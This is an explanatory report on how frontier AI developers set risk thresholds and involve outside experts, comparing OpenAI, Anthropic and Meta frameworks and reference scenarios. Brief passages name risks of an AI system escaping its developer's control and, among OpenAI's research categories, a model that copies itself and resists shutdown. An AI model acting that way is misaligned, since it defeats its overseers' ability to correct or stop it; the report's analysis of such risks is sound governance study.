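# How frontier AI developers use expert judgement to set risk thresholds

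## What is a threshold, and why does setting one call for expert judgement?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy for how the company will identify, assess and limit the risk that its models help to cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and the company promises to add safeguards or hold the model back once a model can do it.

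These promises are conditional. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026, states that if a model knows enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model). The required safeguards can be fairly specific. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, Anthropic pairs its chemical and biological thresholds with automatic filters, limits on access and security controls.

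Thresholds appeal to developers because a company can commit itself before the danger exists. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, argues that they spare developers from paying for safeguards too early or rushing to put them in place too late. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

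### One threshold in use

OpenAI's framework defines two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level would make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it.

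In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. The "then" half therefore took effect. OpenAI restricted network and tool access, strengthened the protection of the weights, monitored Astra's actions in training and evaluation, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra does meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

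The wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. In November, the company proposed industry-wide limits, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, 2026, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

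The definition of Critical describes a model, without specifying a probability of harm, a number of victims or a sum of money. How much risk OpenAI will accept from such a model is a separate question, and the closest answer in the framework text that METR quotes is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### From tolerance to safeguard

Risk tolerances, capability thresholds and safeguard requirements are easy to confuse. A *risk tolerance* limits harm by setting a maximum probability for a given amount of damage. A *capability threshold* describes what a model can do, and a *safeguard requirement* describes the protection around the model. Other industries start from the tolerance. The US aviation regulator, for example, wants failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers work back from that figure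 to design the aircraft.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI developers work back in a similar way, using the procedure below. The paper uses "risk threshold" for what this report calls a risk tolerance.

1. Define the tolerance. Their own template caps, at Y percentage points, the rise in the chance that cybercriminals do X amount of economic damage with the help of an AI system.
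2. Build risk models, which map the paths from a model's abilities, and from other risk factors, to the harm. A complete map is out of reach for a technology with so many uses, so they would begin with a few key scenarios.
3. Find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance. This becomes the capability threshold.

The same risk models then help to pick out the safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

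The first step takes more work than it appears to, because a tolerance means little until someone has decided which harms it covers, over what period and where. Koessler and colleagues give an example from rocket launches. US rules used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) and later switched to 1 in 10,000 for all three together. The two rules are about equally strict, even though the second figure is more than three times as high, because it covers all three hazards. A developer that sets a tolerance for biological attacks alone should therefore choose a lower number than one whose tolerance covers every catastrophe its models might cause.

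A second proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), makes the links measurable by translating a tolerance into pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for danger, usually a score on a capability test. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for protection, such as how often users get past the model's refusals. Each risk indicator has a trigger value, which is paired with a control score that the developer must reach once the model has passed the trigger. If the developer cannot reach that score, development stops until it can.

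In their example, which they label as fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench (a set of cybersecurity tasks) would require security level 3, on a scale of how hard the weights are to steal, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The example includes all three elements of the chain (the capability score, the required security and the risk limit), which most real thresholds do not.

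In symbols, let $R(c, s)$ be the yearly risk from a model with capability $c$ behind safeguards $s$, and let $T$ be the tolerance. The chain then comes down to one condition:

$$R(c, s) \le T$$

With the safeguards a company already has, the capability threshold is the lowest $c$ at which the condition fails. The safeguard requirement is the weakest $s$ that restores it. Campos and colleagues describe this as a three-way relationship, in which any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determine the third. They add that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice they can mainly vary capability.

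A made-up example shows what has to go into $R$. Suppose the tolerance is that a model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a very damaging cyberattack. Ten criminal groups each attempt one attack a year, and without the model each has a 0.05% chance of success, for a total of about 0.5% a year. With the model's help, each group's chance rises to 0.3% and the total to about 3%. The model adds 2.5 points, which is over the limit. Now suppose safeguards keep eight of the ten groups from getting any help. The total falls to about 1%, so the model adds half a point and the company may proceed. The arithmetic is easy, but the four inputs are hard to estimate: how many groups try, how well they do alone, how much the model helps them, and how many of them the safeguards keep from getting that help.

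The two proposals differ on how binding the tolerance should be. Campos and colleagues treat it as a limit that the developer commits not to exceed. Koessler and colleagues want it to inform thresholds without determining them, because they consider today's risk estimates too unreliable to support a strict rule. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates, if the capability brings large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates.

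That caution is reasonable, but a company that may set the estimate aside regains some freedom to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has run was acceptable. Preventing this is one of their main reasons for wanting a tolerance stated in advance. They also point out that a strict rule has its own weakness, because the more that depends on a risk estimate, the stronger the incentive to produce a low one. The proposal in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* has this weakness too, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that numerical links between capabilities and risks remain hard to establish.

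Most companies have started with capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Early in 2025 Campos and colleagues found no developer with an explicit risk tolerance of the kind they describe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defends the choice of capability as a compromise between computing power and risk. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, since small models can be harmful and large ones benign. Risk is what everyone cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it well.

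### Why the numbers come from experts

There are broadly three ways to estimate how likely a harm is: from past data, from a model of how the harm comes about, or by asking people who know the field. Aviation and nuclear power can use past data because they have decades of records on how often components fail. Frontier AI has very little such data. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers' risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers in them are "often estimates based on expert consultation rather than historical data".

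The shortage varies by risk. Biological weapons and cyberattacks have a history, but according to the Forum, an AI system escaping its developer's control has no precedent and no established method of assessment. Even a long history of cyberattacks mainly helps estimate the first two inputs in the invented example, the number of groups and how often they succeed without help. It provides little evidence about the third, the difference a new model makes, which is the input the threshold depends on. Past failure rates are also a poorer guide to misuse than to accidents, such as a worn valve failing in a power plant, because attackers deliberately look for the weakest point.

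Tests of a model inform a risk estimate but don't settle it. A benchmark can show that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but someone still has to judge how that affects a criminal gang's chances against a real company. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests a way to make this judgement openly. Cybersecurity experts would take part in a Delphi survey, in which they answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers. They would be asked which task a model must complete before it raises the probability that a criminal group gets malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Developers would then build the test from the tasks the experts name, so expert judgement would establish what a score means for real-world risk before the results are in.

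Choosing which experts to ask is difficult because nobody holds all the relevant knowledge. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. A microbiologist can estimate how much a model helps someone obtain a pathogen, but has no special authority to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable. Under both proposals, regulators should set that tolerance, and the Frontier Model Forum itself says that the final decision needs public debate.

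Governments and companies have agreed that AI developers should seek input from others when setting thresholds. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, signatories set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They should define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they decided on them. They also undertake to say how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks.

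This requirement is weak because the text does not define a trusted actor, so a company could ask one friendly consultant and still comply. The text also does not require anyone to state a risk tolerance in numbers, since a threshold may be based on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the context of deployment. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a parallel statement in which countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds with companies, civil society and academia.

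### Setting a threshold and judging a model against it

Experts need a well-defined question. They cannot estimate how much a model would help a terrorist, for example, until someone has specified what the terrorist knows and owns, what the plan is, and what would have happened without the model. A *reference scenario* is a fixed description of these details. It covers the actor, the means, the harm and the baseline, which is the world without the model or with only other tools.

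The term "reference scenario" comes from Google. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes and Google replaced in April 2026, placed one threshold at the point where a model gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift "in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is the improvement in an actor's chances, or the fall in cost, over the baseline. Most companies use other terms. Meta writes "threat scenario"; one of its examples is a small cell of low- or moderately skilled people who can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. OpenAI and several others write "threat model", which tends to mean the broader account of how a model could lead to a harm. A change in that account can change the threshold. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that it would "better track the threat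 model of concern".

Experts can contribute at two points, which the Seoul text lists as separate duties. They can help set a threshold by saying what a model would have to be capable of before the risk became unacceptable. They do this ahead of time, about a model that may not exist yet. They can also judge whether a particular model has crossed an existing threshold. By then they have the model and its test results, often with a release date approaching. The company must also judge whether its safeguards have brought the remaining risk low enough to go ahead.

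Setting a threshold and judging whether a model has passed it are separate jobs, and either can be done badly while the other is done well. Experts may measure a model accurately against a threshold that is far too high, or a company may have a sensible threshold but tests too weak to show that a model has passed it. Setting a biological threshold requires people who know how weapons programmes succeed and fail. Judging a model against that threshold requires the same knowledge, as well as people who can get the model to show everything it can do.

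Astra was a case of judging a model against an existing threshold, and OpenAI based its August conclusion on test results "in addition to expert assessments". But the judging also involved a little threshold-setting after the model was built. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and whoever assessed Astra had to decide how many that is. They also had to choose a standard of proof. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, more than three weeks before it was ready to say that it had. Waiting for the firmer finding would have delayed those controls, so the same threshold would have given less protection.

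## Whom do developers consult, and who decides?

OpenAI itself made both findings about Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. They would measure Astra against a definition that OpenAI had published in April 2025, so they would be consulted too late to influence that definition.

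Many frameworks commit developers to both internal and external oversight, which METR lists among the frameworks' common elements. The procedures for this oversight are quite different at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the High and Critical levels. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The later document has its own tiers, and its highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. In the post announcing it, OpenAI called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

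The main body at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI develops a threat model for each area of risk, and SAG reviews and approves it. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that SAG evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies.

When a new model is nearly ready, OpenAI staff run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". Outside specialists are most likely to be involved in a deep dive, which may include laboratory studies by a third party, consultations with experts, or red-teaming, in which people try to make the model behave harmfully.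 If the model has crossed the threshold, a further report covers the safeguards, and SAG judges whether they reduce the risk enough.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also act without SAG, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

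The board is the check on leadership's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports, and the board may reverse them, but only after leadership has made them. The framework does not require directors to know anything about weapons or hacking.

A change to a threshold takes the same path, in which SAG reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. No step calls for an outside opinion. This matters more now because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the document dates to 2023, and OpenAI is revising it as its models approach or cross the thresholds it first outlined there. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting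 the framework two weeks before it placed Astra at that level. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version.

It is also unclear who now does the drafting. In February 2025, OpenAI had a preparedness team whose job was to identify, forecast and quantify potential catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported the team's disbandment in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives the newspaper's account, in which the work on biological and cyber risks moved to other teams at OpenAI. The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has a team that works only on catastrophic risks, but in both the drafting stays inside the company.

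### Three sentences on outside experts

The governance framework's chapter "Input from external experts" has three sentences, all of which use the word "may". OpenAI may seek input from experts and other stakeholders to help it assess systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm) or decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. This may include independent evaluators, stress tests of the safeguards on a model that is near a new tier, or an expert opinion to help SAG assess a planned release. OpenAI may also rely on commissioned research, published research and discussions with specialists.

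This list does not include drawing the tiers, although "systemic risk assessment" could be read to include it. Other chapters describe slightly more consultation. When OpenAI decides which risks the framework should cover, it takes feedback, "where appropriate", from academics, independent experts, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, the US government and the European Commission. When it accepts the risk of a release, it writes a justification that draws on recommendations from SAG and external experts, "as available and appropriate".

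The chapter on changing the framework lists only insiders as people who may propose a change: SAG, the executive leadership and five senior officers, including the Head of Preparedness. The legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI publishes these changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. An outside expert, such as a university microbiologist who thinks the biological tier is in the wrong place, would have to persuade someone on the list to propose a change.

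### Anthropic's two procedures

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate procedures for assessing models and changing thresholds, and only the assessment procedure includes a role for outsiders.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months to explain what dangers its models pose and why it is going ahead with them. In-house specialists assess the models and draft each report. The company then collects internal comments on weak methods and missing evidence, and will "usually" also seek comments from trusted outsiders with relevant expertise. The draft and all comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models.

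Anthropic can still skip outside comments because it says only "usually", but that is a firmer commitment than OpenAI's "may". Readers can at least expect outside comments and ask why a particular report had none.

After approving a report, the two officers send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The policy does not require them to send the external feedback, though Anthropic may well share it anyway. The officers need explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, that is, on how little its models add to the dangers that other developers' models already pose.

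The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the thresholds, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because the board has to agree beforehand. But the policy gives outside experts no role in these changes. It also gives the Responsible Scaling Officer a lot of influence over every stage, since the same person helps propose changes, interprets the policy, and shares the final say on whether an assessment is good enough.

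The policy's changelog partly shows how Anthropic revises a threshold. In July 2026 the company changed its threshold for AI that automates research, "in light of further issues that have come up in discussion". The main issue was whether the threshold would be crossed if overall AI progress held steady or slowed, but would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not, since the trend might simply continue and the company's concern is a runaway acceleration. It added that the threshold, which it had already adjusted once in April, "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic explains its reasoning clearly enough for readers to dispute it, but does not identify who took part in the discussion or say whether any of them worked outside the company.

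### Meta's workshops

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* provides for outside involvement at the earliest stage, the search for new risks. The company periodically holds workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes and new ways AI could lead to them. External specialists attend "where relevant". If the group finds something new, Meta designs tests for it, again consulting outsiders where relevant. According to a footnote, the work on certain risks necessarily involves government officials because they have the specific knowledge.

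These workshops can affect the thresholds directly. Meta places a model at its High level if deployment could substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios it has identified, so an expert who gets a scenario added to the list broadens the threshold without changing its wording.

Meta also acknowledges "quite considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI capabilities will develop and how soon. It does not explain how it chooses between experts who disagree, though optimists and pessimists would presumably produce different lists in the same workshop.

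When Meta assesses a particular model, it consults internal experts and, where appropriate, external ones. It lists engineering, product management, compliance and privacy, security, legal and policy as example disciplines. Expertise in these fields would not enable someone to judge whether a protocol for growing a pathogen would work, though Meta's framework does mention external experts in its passage on red-teaming for cyber, chemical and biological risks. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the model a risk level. One passage lets either of them approve deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, is also responsible for updating the framework.

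| Company | Outsiders' part in thresholds and scenarios | Outsiders' part in judging a model | Who changes thresholds | Who decides on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Feedback "where appropriate" | May test it, stress-test safeguards or advise SAG | Leadership, on SAG's recommendation | Chief executive or designee; board may reverse |
| Anthropic | None stated | "Usually" comment on the draft Risk Report | Board, consulting the Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
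| Meta | Join workshops "where relevant" | Join risk assessment and red-teaming where appropriate | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | Chief AI Officer or Director |

None of the three companies treats an outside expert's advice as binding. This is defensible, since whoever is accountable for a decision should make it, but outsiders cannot tell when a company has gone ahead despite a warning.

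### Four jobs for an outside expert

How much an expert can change depends on the job the company gives her. Suppose a company plans to set its biological threshold at the point where a model can guide a complete beginner, and a virologist believes that the real danger comes from trained people who lack one particular skill. If the company consults her before it settles the threshold, she can say so. If it hires her to write the test, she can at least include questions about that skill. If it gives her the finished model to probe, she can report how much it helped her. If it sends her the final assessment to review, she can object that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence. But the threshold is fixed by then, so she may find that the company has correctly applied a rule she thinks is wrong.

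OpenAI and Meta both describe the first of these jobs, advising on the threshold, though with hedges. OpenAI reports in a footnote that its threat models use information from external experts as well as its own teams. Its firmest commitment is to develop threat models with external experts for what it calls Research Categories, and it states this commitment without a "may" or a "where appropriate". These categories are possible dangers, such as a model that copies itself and resists shutdown, for which OpenAI does not yet have thresholds.

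The easiest outside influence to trace is Meta's influence on its competitor OpenAI. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the risk meets five criteria, and it says Meta's earlier framework partly inspired them. Four of the five closely match the four in Meta's current version: a plausible route to the harm, great severity, an outcome that nobody could bring about with existing tools, and damage that is immediate or beyond repair. Such borrowing spreads good ideas, but it also means that a harm that builds up slowly can fall outside both companies' thresholds for the same reason. It also makes agreement between their frameworks weaker evidence than if each company had reached its list independently.

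The people who build a test influence how a threshold works in practice, because a threshold in words, such as meaningful help to a novice, has no effect until someone turns it into tasks and a score. "Domain experts" developed OpenAI's biological tests, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. OpenAI does not say whether these experts were its own employees. It chooses the score itself, so a specialist may write the questions but have no say in whether 50% or 80% correct should cause concern.

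There is more evidence of outsiders probing models than of their doing any other job. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, according to its account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months. The range of languages suggests that much of this large exercise was a search for everyday harms across cultures, and the figures don't show how many of the red-teamers knew about weapons. The agencies and organisations that OpenAI planned to approach about Astra also count as outside testers, as do the outside parties who run some of Anthropic's evaluations.

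In the last step, outsiders review the conclusion. These include Anthropic's usual outside commenters and any independent experts whom OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "may opt" to ask for an opinion. Anthropic also has a more formal external review, which it requires only in narrow circumstances.

Most of the concrete provisions therefore concern the later jobs. The Preparedness Framework lists three tasks for outsiders (testing a model's capabilities, stress-testing its safeguards and giving SAG an opinion), all of which require a model to work on. The frameworks name too few partners to show whether most named partners have later roles. The few that OpenAI names, the Frontier Model Forum and the governments, are involved at the early stage, when it decides which risks to cover. The Forum is only partly external, since OpenAI is a member.

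### How companies choose their advisers

Developers publish only brief criteria for choosing advisers. OpenAI wants individuals or organisations with "deep expertise" in the relevant risk area, such as biology, and notes that they may not be experts in AI. Meta asks for relevant domain expertise. Anthropic asks for relevant expertise and trust but does not specify who must trust the advisers. The Seoul commitments have the same gap in their reference to "trusted actors".

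Anthropic has much better criteria for its formal external reviewers, who must understand how tests of AI models can mislead, have reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. But Anthropic's policy applies these rules only to formal reviewers. People who comment on drafts, whom the company will probably consult far more often, could own shares in it.

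An adviser who hopes for another contract has a reason to agree with the company. Anthropic recognises this problem and rules out reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its framework whether it pays its other advisers. Paying them is reasonable because the work is slow and specialised, but readers need to know about it to weigh the advice.

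Developers also leave out how many experts they consulted and in which fields. One company might ask twelve virologists about a draft threshold, hear from eleven that it is far too high, and keep it. Another might ask a single consultant, who approves. Both could truthfully write that external expert advice had informed their threshold. Reporting the number of experts, their fields and how many had serious objections would distinguish the two cases without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

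OpenAI discloses little more about SAG than about the outsiders. It promises the group "provides a diversity of perspectives", but its framework doesn't include the members' names, the group's size or a list of fields that members must cover. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation on a model's capabilities and safeguards, with some limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI publishes the reasoning behind a deployment decision, but may redact or summarise it.

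### Are there good reasons for so much discretion?

Secrecy is the best of the companies' reasons, because few people would want them to publish the obstacles that hold up weapons programmes. The case for it is strongest for nuclear weapons, since the knowledge needed to build one is classified. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting, so it plans to work with national security officials instead. Meta withholds the detailed steps in its threat scenarios while it decides how to balance openness against security.

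But this only justifies keeping the content of the advice secret, not the number of advisers, their fields or whether they disagreed. Anthropic already does something similar in its Risk Reports, where it discloses that it has redacted something and tries to explain why briefly without revealing what it removed. Naming advisers is harder, because someone known to advise on biological weapons might attract unwelcome attention, but a company could name institutions instead. In the nuclear example, if governments hold the decisive knowledge, a company that sets a threshold alone is guessing, so consultation should be compulsory.

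The companies also point to a scarcity of outside reviewers and experts. OpenAI will have third parties test a model "when available and feasible", and test safeguards if "high quality" testing is available. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its reports. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to a small number of world-leading experts, in the hundreds according to a footnote, whose skills are the main barrier to making such weapons. Some of these experts presumably work for governments and can't advise a company.

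Experts' time is scarce, but that supports a different division of labour from the one in the frameworks. OpenAI writes that it relies on automated tests because it releases models more often than ever. It reviews its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and Meta reviews its own framework at least annually. If a company can get only a few days of a leading virologist's time each year, those days would do more good at the annual review, where her advice would apply to every later model, than in a test of one release that a newer model may replace in a few months. Testing also needs experts, since a threshold is useless if nobody competent checks models against it, and some dangers become visible only when an expert works with the model. Even so, a shortage of experts is a poor reason to leave the thresholds to insiders.

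Speed is a third consideration. OpenAI has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. When a company wants to restrict a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, it would be worse off if it had to convene a panel first. But speed matters mainly when a company wants to tighten its controls. A company that wants to raise a threshold or relax a safeguard can nearly always wait a few weeks to consult experts.

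The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to back up that claim. It does not have to ask an outside expert whether its judgement about overall risk is right.

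## What scenarios are the experts' judgements tied to?

If OpenAI asked an outside expert whether matching a less careful rival would raise the overall risk, the expert would need a reference scenario to answer. Without one, two experts with identical beliefs about a model can give very different answers.

### The parts of a scenario

In an invented example, five people with ordinary programming skills and $200,000 have one year to shut down a large hospital chain's computers for a week. They have the new AI model, an internet connection and publicly available hacking tools. The experts estimate how much more likely these people are to succeed than the same five people with the same money and time, but only the tools and AI models of 2023.

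Changing any of the details could change the answer:

- **Actor and skill.** A professional hacker already knows much of what the model could teach a beginner. But she may also be better at spotting the model's mistakes, so it isn't obvious which of them it helps more.
- **Resources.** With $20 million, the group could hire professionals, and the model might add little.
- **Other tools.** The attackers may combine the model with hacking software or other models. Meta tries to account for the tools that already exist when it tests a model, and may examine how several models could share a task.
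- **Harm and scale.** Shutting down one clinic for an hour is much easier than shutting down a whole chain for a week.
- **Baseline.** This is what the group has in the comparison case, here the tools and models of 2023.
- **Time period.** Given ten years, the group might manage without the model, which would then mostly save them time.

The experts estimate two probabilities, and the uplift is the difference between them:

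$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with the baseline})$$

If the scenario omits a detail, such as the length of time involved, each expert has to assume one, usually without telling anyone. If one expert assumes a year and another assumes five, the difference between their judgements looks like a disagreement about the model.

### How the companies fill in the parts

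Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons specifies more of these parts than most. It covers models that would let a team complete a whole weapons project without recruiting a specialist from the few hundred or so whose skills such work now requires. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

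An expert could use this description, but she would still have to decide how long the team has and how reliably it must succeed, since a team that "could" complete the project might do so nine times in ten or once in a hundred. Most of the figures are only examples, so she might also wonder whether a team with $500,000 counts.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has become less specific. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduces the earlier wording, which described attackers who started without specialised expertise and had funding and up to one year. Anthropic compared what they could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The current wording describes people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic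 damage. It no longer mentions funding, a deadline or a baseline for comparison.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that meaningfully helps "novices" create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI sets the scale of harm in a separate definition, which describes severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

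That definition seems to have little effect on where OpenAI sets the threshold. OpenAI's governance framework also covers much less severe harms, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but its top two biological and chemical tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. OpenAI therefore uses nearly the same capability descriptions for harms whose minimum financial losses differ by a factor of more than a hundred. An expert who judges whether a model can help a novice create a "known threat" does not have to consider how many people the threat would kill.

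The Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI says Astra met, specifies even less of the scenario. It describes attacks that a model can carry out without human help, but doesn't include an attacker, budget or baseline. Leaving these out makes some sense when the model does the work itself, but it means experts can agree that Astra is Critical without estimating how likely anyone is to use it for an attack.

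Meta works backwards from the harm. It first names a catastrophic outcome, then describes threat scenarios that could bring it about, and then lists the capabilities that would enable each scenario. One of Meta's cybersecurity examples goes as follows:

1. The outcome is that an AI system finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
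2. In the threat scenario, the flaws are ones that teams of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find. The AI system makes finding and exploiting them much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI.
3. The enabling capability is reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real-world code.
4. Testing starts with simple hacking challenges, each of which the model gets ten attempts to solve. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" for this risk. Otherwise the model is provisionally High until it has taken harder tests, such as exploiting a critical flaw in popular software.

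A critic can challenge each link in the chain separately. She might accept the scenario, for instance, but doubt that a model has to do well on simple puzzles before it can find flaws in real software. However, Meta does not define "large-scale" casualties or "significant" losses, so the first link is vague.

| | Anthropic, novel weapons | OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Meta, known medium-impact weapons |
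|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Novice with a basic technical background | Small cells of low or moderate skill |
| Resources | Millions of dollars | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harm | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Catastrophic", without a figure |
| Baseline | Best AI models of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
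| Time period | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### One consensus, several questions

The differences between companies are easy to miss because their thresholds are worded similarly. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members' frameworks contained slight variations on the same biological threshold. A model meets this threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

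Some of the variations substantially change what experts have to judge. Amazon's version required that a non-expert could reliably produce *and* deploy a weapon, while OpenAI's required only that a novice could create a threat. A model that helped with producing a weapon but not with deploying it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. Google's version referred to a "low-resourced actor" and a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties, so experts also had to consider the actor's resources and the number of victims.

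All the companies qualify uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers must decide what this means, and suggests that they agree on a definition. The answer depends partly on whether they measure uplift in relative or absolute terms. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, one expert may call this significant because the chance has tripled, while another who accepts the same figures may place the model below the threshold because the chance has risen by only 0.2 percentage points.

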